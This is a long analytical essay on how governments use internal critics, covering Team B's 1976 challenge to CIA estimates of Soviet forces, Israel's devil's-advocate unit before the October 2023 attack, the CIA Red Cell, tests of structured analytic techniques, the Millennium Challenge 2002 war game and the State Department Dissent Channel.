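The Boston Globe reported on the exercise on 20 October, while the panels were still working. The New York Times put the story on its front page on 26 December, a few weeks before Jimmy Carter became president. Carter had promised to continue arms talks with Moscow and cut the defence budget by $5 billion, so many commentators saw Team B as a manoeuvre to stop him. Pipes points out that the board had proposed the experiment long before anyone knew who would win the election.

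The Senate committee could not establish who had leaked the details. Bush and Leo Cherne, by then the board's chairman, had both given instructions not to leak. But Bush spoke to the Times reporter before the December story appeared, and so did Pipes, after a senior CIA official encouraged him to.

The leaks revealed Team B's conclusion, but its evidence remained secret. People could not check the reasoning, so they argued about motives. Pipes complained that not one of the articles he collected addressed whether Team B was right. When the first leaks appeared, he had suggested that Bush and the board release a short official statement, but they refused. A statement summarizing both sides' arguments might have improved the debate, although it could not have settled a question that depended on secret evidence.

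### How Team B reasoned

Team B chiefly accused the CIA of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Many American strategists believed in mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side would start a nuclear war if each could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. On this view, nuclear weapons were useful only for deterring an attack, and a country with enough of them had little reason to build more.

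The panel argued that the agencies relied too heavily on "hard" data from satellites and listening devices. The data could show how many missiles the Soviet Union had but not why it wanted them, so analysts explained its motives using American assumptions. Team B looked instead to Soviet military writings, Russian history and the combined pattern of weapons programmes. It concluded that Soviet leaders wanted superiority, believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and might expect to be strong enough within ten years to challenge the West directly.

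Team B sensibly asked what Soviet leaders believed, but it interpreted the evidence so that very little could count against its theory. It took Soviet leaders at their word when they wrote about victory, but assumed they were trying to influence foreign opinion when they reassured Westerners in private. The panel agreed that the Russians had generally avoided military confrontations with the United States, but attributed this to temporary weakness. Each interpretation might be correct, but Team B was treating both threats and restraint as evidence of danger.

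The clearest example concerns American missile submarines, which were hard to find. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on detecting them by means other than sound, such as magnetic fields and disturbances in the water, but no working system had appeared. Team B found this "difficult to understand", given the investment, and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some systems and would deploy more in the next few years.

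Heavy spending was a reason to take the possibility seriously, but seeing no system was not. Suppose an analyst began by thinking there was an even chance that a system was in service, and that American intelligence would have noticed one 60% of the time. After seeing nothing, the analyst should put the chance at

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 29%.

The result depends on the starting estimate, but finding no evidence can never make a hidden system more likely, because that outcome is at least as probable when no system exists as when one does. If American intelligence had no chance of detecting a system, the estimate should not change.

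The panel had a better point on the same subject. The agencies had predicted that the Soviets would have little potential over the next ten years to find and track submarines in the open ocean, while admitting that they knew little about the research. Team B called the prediction overconfident and asked for a review by neutral scientists.

Team B treated the Backfire bomber similarly. The agencies thought the plane was mainly for use against Europe and China. Team B acknowledged the evidence for this: the Soviets had few tanker aircraft, had practised little refuelling and had flown the bomber on fairly short missions. But it argued that the programme was young and that the plane's purpose might not become clear until more were in service. That was a reasonable argument for waiting to judge the bomber's purpose, but the panel also warned that large numbers of Backfires would add to the threat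 against the United States.

### The forecasts and what happened

Garthoff judged that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate proved wrong. The table compares some of Team B's claims with what he reports.

| Subject | What Team B wrote in 1976 | What Garthoff reports |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | 235 |
| SS-16, a mobile intercontinental missile | The programme would continue and improve | The Soviets deployed none |
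| SS-20, a medium-range missile | The Soviets could quickly convert it to intercontinental range | They converted none |
| Finding submarines without sound | Some systems might already be in service | The threat did not arise |
| Missile accuracy | The agencies had underestimated Soviet progress | Team B overestimated the accuracy of two major missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19 |
| Limits on military spending | Civilian needs were unlikely to restrain strategic forces in the foreseeable future | Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of spending and did not raise it for nine years |

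Some of these claims were warnings about what the Soviets could do, and a warning is not refuted just because the danger never came. But the Backfire figure was a forecast, and it was more than twice the true number. The errors also all made the Soviet Union look more dangerous, which is suspicious. Garthoff does not give the agencies' own Backfire forecast, so Team B's error does not establish that the CIA was right. He thinks the official estimates of this period and later also tended to overstate the threat, in which case Team B was pushing them further in the wrong direction.

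The error about missile accuracy may not have begun with Pipes's panel, whose report referred readers to the separate panel on that subject. The Senate committee praised the "mutual give-and-take" in the accuracy panel's discussions with the agencies, but good cooperation does not show that the panel's conclusions were right. Garthoff gives no accuracy figures and does not assess the technical panels, and the committee's public report praises their contribution without saying what they found. It is fair to say that the technical panels worked better with the CIA than Pipes's panel did, but little evidence supports their reputation for being more accurate.

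Team B's claims about intentions are harder to check than its count of bombers. Garthoff says no evidence has emerged that Soviet leaders ever believed they could survive and win a nuclear war. Team B had thought that Soviet leaders might be challenging the West from a position of superiority ten years after the report, but at that point Mikhail Gorbachev was calling for radical disarmament. Garthoff recommends Anne Cahn's 1998 history of the exercise, *Killing Detente: The Right Attacks the CIA*, whose title makes her view clear.

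### The Senate committee's review

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence supported outside review in principle, finding that earlier estimates would have benefited from experts outside the agencies and that all three panels had made useful technical criticisms. It also criticised the official estimate, as Team B had, for discussing Soviet objectives too briefly to be useful.

The committee objected mainly that Pipes's panel represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion". It also said that the panel had spent much of its effort criticising old estimates when it was supposed to produce alternatives to parts of the new one. Pipes denied that anyone had limited the panel to that task. The committee recommended more outside critiques, but by broadly representative groups under closer supervision. It declined to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union.

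Wallop thought this made the review almost pointless, since the quality of an estimate depends mostly on its accuracy. He was right that good procedure does not make up for a wrong answer. But in 1978 the committee could already judge whether the contest had been fair, while nobody could yet know how many Backfire bombers the Soviets would have in 1984. It would have been more useful to ask both sides for dated forecasts that someone could score later.

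Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of members who disagreed with past estimates, because the purpose was to find out why those estimates had been misleading. He added that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used sceptics of the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead that turned out not to exist. This is the best argument for a one-sided panel, and in 1964 a panel like Team B might well have improved the forecast of Soviet missile numbers. But the argument holds only if the sponsor already knows which way the estimates are wrong.

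Senator Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for political pressure on the estimate and argued that it had intimidated people with more balanced views. Pipes says that it freed analysts inside the agencies who had been silent or confined to footnotes. Both could be true, since the exercise could have made it easier for people who agreed with Team B to speak and harder for those who disagreed.

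Pipes questioned the committee's impartiality. He says its staff gave the drafting to a recently retired CIA employee who later returned to the agency. He also says the first draft contained slanders, which the committee removed after he and two colleagues objected. The committee says it interviewed people from both sides and the advisory board. Still, a former CIA employee was a poor choice to judge a dispute between the CIA and its critics. By the time the committee's review appeared, Carter had abolished the board.

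### Was the CIA mirror-imaging?

Team B's defenders can fairly say that the agencies had made false assumptions about Soviet aims. Garthoff confirms that the low forecasts of the 1960s rested partly on the belief that Moscow would be content with enough missiles for deterrence. Stoertz himself agreed that estimates written after 1976 were better, partly because they paid more attention to Soviet military doctrine, and he gave the outside panels some of the credit. In January 1977 the agencies agreed that the Soviets had never accepted mutual assured destruction.

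Mirror-imaging may not be the best explanation for the earlier mistakes, however. Garthoff finds it hard to understand why analysts expected the Soviets to stop at a few hundred missiles when the United States, which was also concerned with deterrence, had chosen to build more than 1,000. If the analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders would behave like American ones, they would have predicted a larger force. They instead judged the Soviet Union by an American theory of deterrence that the United States itself had not followed.

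The CIA's defenders can also overstate their case. A draft CIA memorandum, *The B Team Report* (1977), considered whether Team B's report might be "a useful but unsteady step in the right direction". That seems a reasonable description of the idea of outside criticism and of the demand that analysts state their assumptions about Soviet aims, but it is too favorable to the weapons forecasts.

### Designing a fairer contest

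Garthoff concluded that the government had needed "a more imaginative and far-seeing 'Team C'". At the least, it needed someone whose job was to argue, as forcefully as Pipes did, that the estimate was too alarming. The intelligence agencies contained milder views, but their analysts had to defend a negotiated official text. With two outside teams arguing opposite sides, Bush would have had to compare their evidence instead of deciding how far to move towards one team's view.

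The exercise had no neutral judge. The advisory board proposed the contest because it thought the estimates were too low, and then heard the closing presentations. Bush was responsible for the official estimate and had also approved its critics. A better arrangement would have had people with no stake in either conclusion choose the teams, word the question and record which arguments the agency accepted or rejected. Matching the teams in seniority would also have helped. Even then, Bush would have had to decide how to handle disagreements that the evidence could not settle.

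In terms of the three-step test, Team B's objections easily reached the people in charge, but many were unsound. An organisation that worries only about getting dissent heard could repeat this mistake, because well-connected critics who share a strong opinion are often heard most easily.

Team B is a single case, but its three panels can be compared because they had the same sponsor and worked with the same agencies in the same year. The technical panels had more productive discussions, but they also had narrower questions. A balanced panel on Soviet intentions might have ended in the same deadlock, or a one-sided panel on air defences might have worked well.

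## Standing red teams in armies and intelligence services

Team B broke up after a few months, but some armies and intelligence services employ critics permanently. A standing unit has time to learn its subject, keeps its access to secret material and does not need a new sponsor for every argument. But its colleagues also have years to get used to its criticism, and may stop taking it seriously.

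### The Israeli devil's-advocate unit

After Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise in October 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up an office to argue against its own assessments. The office was called Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". In 1985 the CIA's journal reprinted an Israeli article on how the office worked, as James Marchio mentions in the CIA's *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (2023).

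In September 2023 most Israeli officials believed that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, was deterred and wanted quiet. The head of the IDF's devil's advocate unit disagreed. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a Channel 12 report that he expected Hamas to start a confrontation soon, because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. He sent this warning in writing on 21 and 26 September to decision-makers in the army and the government. He also made the case at an annual strategy session on 26 September and at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence the next day. On 7 October Hamas attacked, killing at least 1,195 people and abducting 251, according to CTC Sentinel (2024), a journal published at West Point.

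The account comes from a letter that the officer wrote two months after the attack, when everyone in Israeli intelligence had a reason to show that they had given warning. But he named dates and recipients, which his superiors could easily check. His objection therefore seems to have been right on its main point and to have reached the decision-makers. The quoted parts of the letter don't include their reply, but they evidently did not prepare for the attack.

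The warning's usefulness is less clear. A "confrontation" with Hamas could have meant another exchange of rockets and air strikes, and the quoted parts of the notes don't mention thousands of men crossing the border. A general who accepted every word might have readied the missile defences and left the fence thinly guarded. According to The Jerusalem Post, the military's own investigations, published in February 2025, found that Israel's soldiers, security services and politicians had failed mainly by not considering a mass invasion. The devil's advocate may not have considered one either.

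A sergeant in Unit 8200, part of military intelligence, had the missing detail. In late September or early October the sergeant emailed senior intelligence officers about a Hamas attack plan, warning that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel responded to the sergeant's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me", in a translation quoted by the Institute for Defense Analyses. The sergeant's dissent was sincere, so Nemeth's experiments suggest it should have had more effect than assigned dissent. It did no better, perhaps because a sergeant was contradicting officers. The sergeant could describe how Hamas would attack, while the head of the red team could explain why it might attack now and had access to top leaders. Together they would have made a much stronger case than either made alone.

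CTC Sentinel attributes the surprise to accumulated problems among politicians and intelligence officers rather than one glaring failure. Reports that Hamas was preparing a large assault went back to 2018. In 2025 the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, appointed an independent panel to examine why the military had not acted on them, according to Yeshiva World News' *Israeli Intelligence Flagged*. Two notes in one week were unlikely to persuade officers who had discounted such reports for five years.

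### Why a permanent critic is easy to ignore

Leaders can have a good reason to discount a unit whose job is to disagree. Suppose the prevailing view is seriously wrong in 5% of assessments. If the unit has to object to every assessment, its objection tells a leader nothing, and the chance of a serious error is still 5%. Now suppose the unit chooses when to object, and does so in 60% of the cases where the prevailing view is wrong and 20% of those where it is right. After an objection, the chance that the prevailing view is wrong is

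(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 14%.

About six in seven of this unit's objections would be false alarms, even though it is quite good at its job. After several years of this, a commander will probably start filing its notes unread. But a 14% chance of war is very high, and cancelling leave or moving a few battalions is a small disruption by comparison. Doing nothing could therefore be a mistake even if the commander reasonably still believes the prevailing view.

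These figures are illustrative, but a real unit could work out its own by recording each objection and what happened afterwards. The example suggests that a standing critic should propose a small precaution with each objection, so that a leader can act on the warning without first agreeing with it.

In *Early Warning Revisited*, a study published on the Israeli military's website, reserve colonel Itai Shapira recommends a kind of early warning focused on changes that undermine the command's own assumptions. He thinks intelligence officers and commanders have to produce it together. This would make it harder for a commander to treat doubt as another department's job, but a critic who works that closely with a commander may also come to share the commander's assumptions.

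### The CIA's Red Cell

The 1973 war surprised American intelligence too. Two days before it began, the agencies judged major hostilities unlikely in their joint watch report. William Colby, the CIA director who later resisted the Team B proposal, told Henry Kissinger that they needed to build "an automatic challenge" into their analysis. Colby's staff spent most of 1974 working out how to do this.

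Most of the managers the staff consulted opposed a permanent devil's advocate. As Marchio recounts, the managers thought that analysts should argue among themselves while drafting, and that people who play a role drift towards extreme positions. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do, other than worry, with an objection the analysts had no reason to think correct. The staff also noticed that the managers preferred the versions least likely to have a real effect, which is a good reason not to let the people who will be criticized design the procedure.

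In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson proposed a compromise. A senior officer would act as devil's advocate only on papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to cause serious harm if wrong. If the possible harm was very serious, the advocate and the official in charge of the paper would also report to the director in writing. This would have solved much of the problem of routine, since people find it harder to ignore a critic who seldom appears. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal.

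The CIA got a standing team of contrarians only after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to Clement's *The Early Years of Intel Integration*, George Tenet, then the agency's director, created the Red Cell the next day. The team was small, consisted mainly of the agency's own analysts and at first focused on terrorism. Marchio quotes its charge to think "out of the box" and write papers "intended to provoke thought rather than to provide authoritative assessment".

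This partly answers the managers' complaint of 1974, because the Red Cell does not have to claim that it is right. It can describe an unlikely attack without persuading the rest of the agency that one is coming. But readers can set aside a paper meant only to provoke thought without answering it. The Red Cell produced ideas and had the director's backing at the start, but there is very little public evidence about whether it changed decisions.

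The Red Cell had existed for about a year when the intelligence agencies wrongly concluded, in October 2002, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Either it objected and did not prevent the error, or it did not object, in which case having a team of contrarians did not ensure that anyone challenged the most important estimate of the period. Iraqi weapons may not have been on its agenda, however.

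### Testing the techniques

After the intelligence failures over 11 September and Iraq, Congress passed a 2004 law calling for alternative analysis, and the agencies began widely training analysts in structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods for checking one's reasoning. Examples include listing assumptions, writing alternative scenarios and appointing a devil's advocate. The training was meant to make criticism part of every analyst's work instead of leaving it to a special unit.

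Artner, Girven and Bruce interviewed managers and analysts for *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. They found that none of the interviewees' agencies routinely measured how the techniques they had adopted affected the quality of analysis.

The RAND team then read 63 intelligence reports as a pilot study. It found the techniques in 18 of them (29%): 6 of 29 CIA assessments, 4 of 14 papers from the National Intelligence Council and 8 of 20 other papers from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Most of these 18 used scenarios. Only one paper pitted two teams of analysts against each other, and it did not state whether they really disagreed or were just carrying out the exercise. None reported using a devil's advocate.

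Papers that used the techniques generally covered a wider range of outcomes. This is a modest point in the techniques' favour, but the reviewers knew which papers used them, and analysts may have chosen them for questions that already had many plausible outcomes. A paper that covers more outcomes can still be wrong about which is likely, and the pilot study did not check whether any of the papers turned out to be right.

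Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock made a more basic criticism in 2018. According to the University of Texas's summary of their article, they questioned whether the techniques improve analysis when nobody can reliably measure overcorrection. Suppose events that an analyst calls 70% likely happen 85% of the time. A technique meant to reduce overconfidence may push the next estimate down to 60%, which is further from the truth. This worry is realistic because an earlier study found strategic intelligence forecasts underconfident. Chang and colleagues also argued that the techniques could add random error, since analysts must make many small choices when applying them and may choose differently.

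Researchers have tested the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses more than any other technique. An analyst draws a grid with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how well each piece fits each hypothesis, from −2 to +2. Only the negative ratings count towards the total, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that, on five pieces of evidence, hypothesis A is rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B is rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so B ranks higher, even though four pieces of evidence strongly support A and only one weakly supports B.

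They then tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts. Each analyst judged which of four tribes a detained man belonged to, using the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him, such as his age and the languages he spoke. Half of the analysts, chosen at random, had just trained in the method and had to use it. These analysts were better at telling which facts were useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of analysts who worked however they liked.

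| Technique | Who took part | What the test found |
|---|---|---|
| Structured hypothesis testing (2000) | Military intelligence analysts | Markedly better accuracy in one experiment, little effect in another |
| Competing hypotheses (2004) | Professionals and people without an intelligence background | Less confirmation bias, but only among the non-professionals |
| Scenarios (2005) | Forecasters in two experiments | Less accurate predictions |
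| Competing hypotheses (2018) | 50 British analysts | Slightly less accurate probabilities |
| Competing hypotheses (2024) | 161 people | The standard grid did not reduce confirmation bias |

Artner and colleagues describe the three oldest tests. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) reports the newest. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, is different from inaccuracy, so only three of the five rows cover whether people got the answer right. Oddly, people in the 2024 experiment did show less bias when the researchers rotated the grid to put the hypotheses in rows. If a detail like that matters, common sense is a poor guide to which techniques will work.

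Mandel and colleagues got a much larger improvement from simple arithmetic. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts, and the average error fell by 61%. An agency can do this without anyone criticising a colleague. But averaging cancels out errors in different directions, so it would not have helped much in Israel in 2023, when nearly everyone had made the same mistake.

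Supporters of the techniques can object that the analysts had only 14 months' experience on average and that the puzzle supplied every hypothesis and probability. In real work the hardest part is often thinking of the right hypothesis, and the techniques may help with that. They also let readers see how an analyst reached a conclusion. These benefits are plausible, but somebody should test them before agencies train thousands more analysts in the techniques.

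### Millennium Challenge 2002

Military red teams usually play the enemy in an exercise and challenge a plan by beating the side that uses it. In the summer of 2002 the US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, a three-week exercise that combined computer simulations with real troops, involved 13,500 participants and cost $250 million. The command wanted to test "rapid decisive operations", the theory that better information and technology would let American forces win quickly. The opponent was a country resembling Iran or Iraq in 2007.

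The command held such exercises regularly. It chose Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who had complained about the previous one, to lead the enemy side. In that earlier exercise, the controllers ruled that American forces had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although the American commander never knew where they were. The command then told Congress that the exercise had supported its theories. It promised Van Riper an honest contest the next year, according to Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*.

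Early in the new exercise, the American side, called Blue, sent an ultimatum demanding surrender. Van Riper, commanding Red, decided to strike first. He sent sensitive orders by courier and signaled with lights instead of radio at his airfields so Blue could not listen in. When Blue's fleet came within range, he attacked it with explosive-laden speedboats and with missiles fired from the shore, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft. Within about ten minutes, Blue had lost 19 ships, including its aircraft carrier.

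This result partly reflected a fault in the simulation, which did not let Blue shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. Van Riper himself describes the fault in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). When a retired naval officer reassessed the battle without any hits from those missiles, only one more ship survived, a cruiser. The controllers still ruled that Red had destroyed just four ships, none of them a major warship. According to Van Riper, they chose that number to leave Blue with enough ships to continue.

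Putting the ships back was defensible. Real paratroopers and marines were waiting at their bases and had only 36 hours for their part in the exercise, and General Buck Kernan, who ran the command, said he had little choice. The restart was also useful, because Blue's commander, B. B. Bell, applied what he had learned and fought off Red's later attacks.

The controllers' next decisions are much harder to defend. They made Red expose its air defences so that Blue could destroy them, and banned it from firing on Blue's troop transports. They refused to let Van Riper use his chemical weapons. When Blue could not assemble enough force to take four islands, they scripted a surrender on two of them. When Blue could not find Red's commander, they scripted his location each day until Blue's special forces killed him, as scheduled. Blue also fired 67 more missile interceptors than the navy could have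 owned, even if its first 50 had arrived a year early.

In the rules that Van Riper reproduced, Blue's ground forces could start fights during the twelve-hour night shift and Red's could not. Some accounts make the rules sound more lopsided. Jones, in the 2024 Washington Post article *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, says that after the restart Blue could start fights and Red could not.

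Van Riper gave up command after six days, when his own chief of staff was already taking orders from the exercise director. He had long been sceptical of the theories and set out to discredit them, so he was not a neutral judge. But his report was more discriminating than his reputation suggests, grading each restriction by how much it would distort the assessment and calling several of them minor. He gave six copies to senior leaders at the command and, Zenko reports, never got a response.

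The command told the press that the exercise had validated all 11 of its main concepts. In its final report, which the public did not see for years, it admitted constraining Red "to the point where the end state was scripted". Van Riper's objection therefore held up despite a correction, and it reached the leaders within minutes, but it did not change what they said about their concepts. It did lead Bell to set up at least 20 red teams in later commands. If the command had stopped the contest after the first battle and presented the rest as training for the troops, it could have met its schedule without treating a scripted win as evidence for its concepts.

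### Failures in public, successes in secret

Micah Zenko, who has studied red teams in government and business, blames their failures mostly on the institutions they serve. A red team needs access to the institution's plans and people, enough independence to say what it finds, and a leader who will back it and act on bad news. Without these, people may hold the exercise mainly to say they did. Zenko's *Red Team* describes a Federal Aviation Administration team that secretly tested airport security before 11 September 2001. The team found weaknesses that terrorists could easily exploit, but the agency's leaders ignored its findings.

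This explanation fits Millennium Challenge well, because Van Riper lost his backing as soon as he threatened the schedule. It fits the Israeli case less well, since the unit's head had access to the top and could say what he thought. It also makes it too easy to blame the leader every time, because rejecting a bad objection can look the same as ignoring a good one. Team B had access and powerful supporters when it exaggerated the Soviet threat.

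Defenders of red teams say their record looks worse than it is because successes stay secret. Journalists have nothing to report when planners quietly fix a flaw that a red team found, but its memos end up in the newspapers when it warns of an attack that then happens. Famous cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often red teams fail.

But secrecy hides failures as well. Van Riper's report stayed classified until 2024, and the public heard of his complaint in 2002 only because someone leaked one of his emails. Secrecy also hides false alarms, which leaders need to know about to judge how seriously to take the next warning. The services could count all of these without publishing anything, by recording each objection when someone makes it and having an outsider score it later.

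## The State Department Dissent Channel

The Dissent Channel lets American employees of the US State Department write to the secretary of state when they sincerely disagree with a policy, whereas members of a red team criticise plans because it is their job. The department set up the channel during the Vietnam War, and staff have used it several hundred times since. Their messages seem to have rarely changed policy, but most are secret, so the channel is hard to judge.

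### From a protest letter to a formal channel

In 1967 Lars Hydle was a young diplomat at the U.S. embassy in Saigon. He later said his superiors reworked reports to make the South Vietnamese government look less bad, and warned him that negative reports could leak to the press. The former diplomat Harry Kopp, who quotes Hydle in *The State of Dissent in the Foreign Service* (2017), thinks the U.S. government confirmed its own preconceptions by refusing to hear honest reports.

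In April 1970 about 250 department employees, including 50 diplomats, sent Secretary of State William Rogers a statement against the American campaign in Cambodia. The statement leaked, and President Nixon wanted the signers fired, but the department kept them.

The department was already reforming its management. Berndt and Holzer, in *The State Department Dissent Channel* (2023), describe a review that produced more than 500 recommendations, including one to let officers submit dissenting statements. This became a rule in February 1971, and officers who could not agree with a report or recommendation could say so in writing "without fear of pressure or penalty". But the rule did not specify who would receive the statement or what that person had to do with it.

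In November 1971 the department instructed staff to keep their dissent in-house, at least at first. The chairman of the Open Forum, a volunteer group of younger officers who discussed alternative policies, objected that nothing obliged the department to act on a dissent. In April 1972 the department formally created the Dissent Channel and put the Policy Planning Staff, which works directly for the secretary, in charge of it.

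### Who may write and who must answer

The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) sets out the procedure in detail. Only American citizens who work for the department or its associated agencies may use the channel, and contractors and retired staff are excluded. The citizenship rule also excludes most local staff at embassies, who outnumbered the department's diplomats and civil servants two to one in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017).

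A message must concern foreign policy, and its author should first have tried the ordinary routes. Nobody has to approve it. An ambassador asked to transmit a message must do so promptly, even if he or she disagrees with it. The Policy Planning Staff then immediately gives copies to the secretary, the deputy secretary and a few others. The staff must acknowledge the message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days.

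Authors sign their messages, but officials may not reveal an author's name or the contents of a message to anyone not on the approved list. Supervisors may not hold a message against its author in a performance evaluation. The inspector general investigates alleged reprisals and leaks, and the penalties range from a letter of reprimand to dismissal and, rarely, criminal punishment.

These rules do much to get an objection to senior officials, but they do not require anyone to investigate it or decide whether it is right. *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, therefore classes the channel as a reporting mechanism, unlike the resolution mechanisms at some technical agencies.

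A reply can therefore meet the deadline without answering the argument. Several former employees told POGO that replies might simply repeat the administration's position. In 1975 a diplomat in the United Arab Emirates protested against restoring full relations with Sudan, where two American diplomats had been murdered. His ambassador called the reply a "typically mealy-mouthed response", according to *Dissent in the Foreign Service* by the journalist Kai Bird (1984).

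The rules made the chair of the Open Forum responsible for checking replies, but this was a weak safeguard. When John Reinertson held the post in the early 1980s, he thought the reply to a message about sanctions on Poland was inadequate and wrote directly to the secretary. An official on the policy staff put the dispute down to "a personality clash". How far a message gets evidently depends on who is secretary, whatever the rules require. A working group within the Open Forum charged in 1984 that the secretary never saw dissent messages, while Antony Blinken said in 2021 that he was reading and answering every one.

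The reply deadline is also too long for urgent warnings. One officer in Poland used the channel to predict that the Polish government was about to impose martial law, and the government did so before anyone had answered him.

### About nine messages a year

Berndt and Holzer report 404 dissent messages in the department's retired files from 1972 to 2017, an average of almost nine a year, with a peak of 33 in 1977. Older counts give 28 or 30 for the peak year. The department and the foreign aid agency had thousands of eligible employees throughout, so using the channel has always been unusual. One former diplomat described it to POGO as a "nuclear option".

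The Foreign Service Journal (2011) printed counts that show how use changed. The averages below are calculated from them.

| Period | Messages | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–1980 (President Carter) | 75 | 19 |
| 1981–1992 (Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush) | 84 | 7 |
| 1994–2001 | 56 | 7 |
| 2002–2010 | 50 | 6 |

Bird writes that everyone agreed the Carter administration had encouraged staff to use the channel, or at least had not stigmatised it. That probably explains some of the surge. But Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Australia, sent as many as a dozen messages in 1977, which would be about a third of that year's total. He wrote so often because his embassy kept refusing to forward his reports. A large number of messages in a year can therefore mean that ordinary communication has broken down.

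A year with few messages can be just as misleading. The journal lists one message in 2002, when the Bush administration was making its case for invading Iraq, and seven in 2003, the year of the invasion. If diplomats had serious doubts about the war in 2002, hardly any used the channel to say so while it could still be stopped. They may have argued in meetings instead, or thought that writing was pointless or dangerous.

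### Messages that changed something

A few messages had a visible result. One from Panama said the Pan-American Highway was so dangerous that travellers needed warning signs, and the signs went up. In 1984 a diplomat in Geneva objected to a rule that made American delegations oppose all new United Nations spending, even on a study of human rights in Soviet-occupied Afghanistan. After two rounds of discussion among senior officials, the department kept the rule but let its UN ambassador make exceptions.

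Another dissent message had a larger but brief success. Under Carter, junior officers at the US mission to the UN opposed the decision to vote for seating the Khmer Rouge, whose regime had killed vast numbers of Cambodians. Their message persuaded Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, but the bureau responsible for the region talked him back into the original decision. One diplomat told Bird that this "took some real arguing."

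In the Geneva and Khmer Rouge cases, the dissenters had help from someone senior. An assistant secretary favoured the Geneva message, and Donald McHenry, who would soon become UN ambassador, helped redraft the one on the Khmer Rouge although he disagreed with it. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a dissenter should look for a sponsor. After the channel delivers a message to the secretary, somebody has to argue for it in meetings the dissenter will not attend.

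The evidence of influence is weaker for David Holmes, who wrote in early 2013 that the department had divided responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan in a confusing way. The American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), the diplomats' union and professional association, gave him an award, saying that his message had led the department's leaders to reassess their approach. The press later reported that the Obama administration planned to close the special office he had criticised, and the Trump administration did close it. The closure fits Holmes's advice, but a new administration could have had many other reasons for it. It is reasonable to believe that he helped start the discussion, but much less certain that he caused the closure.

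The Congressional Research Service calls a leaked 1992 message on Bosnia the one dissent that appears to have affected policy, because people have credited it with helping to prompt the Dayton Accords, which ended the war there in 1995. But three years of fighting and diplomacy came between the message and the agreement, and the policy changed for many reasons. To show that the message mattered, a historian would need to find officials using its arguments in the meetings that led to Dayton.

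### Messages that leaders heard and rejected

The most famous dissent is the Blood telegram, which staff at the US consulate in Dacca, East Pakistan (now Dhaka, Bangladesh), sent in April 1971. They protested the US government's silence while the Pakistani army killed Bengalis there. Archer Blood, the consul general, added a note endorsing the message. People often call the telegram the first use of the Dissent Channel, although the department did not formally create the channel until a year later.

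The telegram reached Rogers and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, but had no effect on policy. Kissinger was secretly using Pakistan as a go-between with China, which neither Blood nor Rogers knew. The dissenters knew about the killings and Kissinger knew about China, much as in a hidden profile, but the procedure only sends information upwards. Blood's staff therefore could not argue that the opening to China did not justify the policy. The department recalled Blood, and his career suffered.

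In 2016, 51 diplomats called for stronger American military action in Syria. Secretary of State John Kerry met several of them, and the press reported that he sympathised with their argument. But he could not decide the matter alone, and the administration did not change its policy.

The largest dissent came in January 2017, when about 1,000 employees signed a message against President Trump's ban on travel from seven mainly Muslim countries. It spread through the department online and leaked before its organisers delivered it. Sean Spicer, the White House press secretary, said the signers "should either get with the program or they can go". A few months later, the Congressional Research Service found no sign that either this message or the one on Syria had shifted policy.

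Kopp argues that a message signed by a crowd is almost certain to leak, and that its real audience is then the public. He has a point, because a president who gives way to a leaked petition also suffers a public defeat. But signing with others is safer than writing alone, and a leader who sees many signatures learns that the doubts go beyond one difficult employee. The argument does not get stronger in proportion to the number of signers, though, if most of them are relying on the same few facts.

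In July 2021, diplomats at the embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that Afghanistan's government could collapse as American troops left and to urge faster preparations for an evacuation, The Wall Street Journal reported the next month. Kabul fell in mid-August, before a substantive reply would normally have been due. Blinken later told senators that he had factored what he "read and heard" into his thinking and actions. He may well have done so, but a leader can say this about any advice. Only a record of which preparations the department began or accelerated because of the cable would show that it made a difference.

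### Does the channel use dissent or contain it?

The historian Hannah Gurman argues that the channel did more to "isolate, discipline, and contain dissent" than to advance what the dissenters wanted. Diplomats who oppose a policy can embarrass a president by resigning, leaking documents or protesting in public. In her view, the channel gives them an approved alternative that lets them feel they have done their duty, while the administration gets credit for tolerating disagreement and the argument stays secret.

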